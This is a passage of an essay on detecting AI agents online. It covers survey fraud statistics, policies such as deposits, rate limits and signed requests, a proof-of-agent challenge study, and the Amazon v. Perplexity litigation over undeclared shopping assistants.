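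Survey fraud is also older than capable AI. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that the researcher Litman found that apparent bots were often people in other countries who knew little English and were answering for money. Some people were buying and selling worker accounts on Facebook. Even a perfect test for AI would not have stopped any of them.

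Even a weak detector can help to measure how bad the problem is, because

AI share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate).

If the second detector in the table flags 160 of 2,000 respondents, the estimated share of AIs is 5.5%. This estimate depends heavily on the false positive rate assumed for the people in the survey. If the true rate were 7% instead of 5%, the estimate would fall to 1.9%. Deleting the flagged answers is riskier than just counting them. If the 5.5% estimate is correct, deletion would remove about 65 AIs and 95 people, and if many of those people were writing in a second language, the survey would lose their opinions.

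The survey firm Verasight replied to Westwood within days that solutions exist, but *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* found that most research platforms do little to verify that participants are human. Checking identities at recruitment would help, but a verified member could still hand each survey to an AI agent. A firm would also need to discourage this, perhaps by phoning some members to ask about their answers.

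### Matching the policy to the harm

Most services don't need to know whether a visitor is human as badly as a pollster does. Their main options require quite different information.

| Policy | What the service must know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block suspected AI | Whether this visitor is AI | Shuts out people by mistake |
| Add friction as suspicion grows | Roughly how likely it is that the visitor is AI | People who behave unusually meet it most often |
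| Limit the rate of activity | Which activity comes from the same party | One party may have many accounts |
| Charge a fee or deposit | Whether the money has arrived | Excludes people who can't pay |
| Judge conduct | What the visitor did | Some harmful acts look innocent one at a time |
| Recognise signed agents | Who signed the request | Dishonest agents don't sign |

Deposits work well against spam because each message earns little. Suppose a platform takes $1 from each new member and returns it after a month without violations. If a spammer makes 10 cents from each account before the platform closes it and keeps the deposit, the spammer loses 90 cents on each one. Most honest members lose nothing, although some people can't spare the dollar or don't want to link their account to a payment. A limit on messages to strangers would also help, and honest members wouldn't have to pay anything.

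A deposit won't deter a swindler who hopes to take $5,000 from one victim. Judging conduct works better against fraud, and it catches human swindlers as well as AI ones. A dating site can look for new accounts that ask several members for money, and a bank can hold the first payment to a new recipient for a day. Systems that judge conduct make mistakes too, and when fraud is rare, many of their flags will be wrong. But someone accused of asking for money can use the messages to dispute the charge, while someone accused of being an AI has no comparable way to answer.

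Vote manipulation is a different problem because a fraudulent vote looks exactly like an honest one. Checking votes one at a time therefore can't identify fraud, and charging a fee would let rich people buy votes. Policy should instead aim to establish how many people are voting, which is the problem personhood credentials address.

Scraping, the copying of a site's pages by a program, does damage only through volume, since each page view is harmless. If a site allows each internet connection 1,000 pages a day, copying ten million pages over one connection takes 27 years. Someone who rents 10,000 home connections can still do it in a day, so a rate limit mainly stops small scrapers. A site can offer higher limits, perhaps for a fee, to companies that sign their requests.

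Blocking on suspicion alone is best kept for cases where a wrong block does very little harm. A site under a flood of traffic might reasonably turn away suspicious visitors for ten minutes, but banning them for life on the same evidence would be hard to defend.

### Letting agents identify themselves

Web Bot Auth, which Cloudflare supports, is a scheme for signing requests. The agent's operator registers a public key and signs each request with the matching private key, and the site checks the signature. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the private key. A person browsing by hand sends no signature, so the check can't misclassify them as an agent.

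A signature identifies who vouches for a request, but not what produced it. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, observe that a simple script can use an agent's identity. They worry that scripts could send floods of junk to services built for agents at almost no cost, and propose that these services ask for evidence that a language model is taking part. This reverses the purpose of a CAPTCHA, since the visitor has to show that it is an AI.

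In the main test, the service fills a story template with random facts to produce a report of about 800 words, then asks a question about it. The service can compute the answer directly from the facts, but the visitor has to understand the text. Eight language models answered 96.5% of the questions correctly, using an average of 1,647 tokens per question. Two simple scripts answered 21% and 4% correctly.

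Those scripts are weak attacks, but the better one would still have a 91% chance of getting through at least once in ten independent attempts. A service would have to limit attempts or ask several questions in a row. It would also have to keep its templates secret, because an attacker who learned them could write a script to extract the answers.

Spammers who already use a language model would pass the challenge. Xu and Li accept this and hope the cost of running the model will discourage large-scale abuse. But at 50 cents per million tokens, one challenge costs less than a tenth of a cent. An attacker could also spread that cost over many requests by using a model to pass the challenge and a script for everything afterwards. Frequent challenges would prevent this but slow down honest agents.

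Xu and Li also tried to recognise agents from their browser traces and behaviour on a shopping site. Four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy, and each correctly labelled all 24 human visits in the test. Those visits came from only four people, so the result is weak evidence of how often such a system would mistake a person for an agent.

### Amazon and the agents that don't say so

Developers have little reason to identify their AI agents to websites that respond by blocking them. This problem underlies Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Perplexity chose not to have Comet send websites a line of text saying that the assistant was active. That text would have let Amazon block the assistant. In October 2025, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of persistently refusing to operate transparently (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease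 and Desist*).

Amazon sued Perplexity that November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon's shop while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, an appeals court, lifted the order on 4 August. Smith (2026), writing for the court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that it was the user who accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers received screenshots from the user's browser and sent back instructions, but never contacted Amazon's servers directly.

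The ruling concerns only what "access" means in the two hacking laws, on the facts then before the court, and it leaves Amazon free to restrict agents through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

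Amazon then turned to contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, it had begun blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta that Amazon says doesn't identify itself either. Muse's users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent breaches the conditions they agreed to as Amazon customers. Contract terms are a sensible tool against an agent that shops through a customer's account, but they are less useful against a scraper that never opened an account and may not have agreed to any terms.

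### Who may turn an agent away?

Site owners want to know when an agent is visiting and to be able to refuse it. Amazon's spokesperson said shopping agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate", as food delivery apps do with restaurants. Amazon also complains that agents bypass its personalised pages and that Muse appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. The appeals court in the Perplexity case considered Amazon's evidence of security risks limited.

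Agent developers reply that the customer is the one shopping. Perplexity compared its assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which fills in a buyer's address and card details without Amazon's permission. The comparison is weaker than Perplexity suggests, since Safari doesn't choose what to buy, but a customer who is free to choose a product by hand has a fair claim to delegate the choice. Developers can also argue that a shop might refuse agents to protect its own business, and Amazon launched its own AI agents in 2025.

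The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of hacking law, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. Smith shared one of their concerns, that this reading could make customers criminally liable for using the assistant. Closing a customer's account is a much milder penalty.

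Privacy advocates can also object to most ways of detecting undeclared agents, because a site that looks for agents by their clicks and typing has to record how everyone clicks and types. A declaration requires much less information. The line of text Amazon wanted would have revealed only that an agent was active in an account whose owner Amazon already knew.

Developers are more likely to declare their agents if they gain something by it. A shop could admit declared agents on the same terms as people, with limits on how fast they browse and how much they buy, and refuse those that break the limits. If it blocks every declared agent instead, developers will stop declaring them, and the shop will again have to look for them in everybody's clicks and typing.
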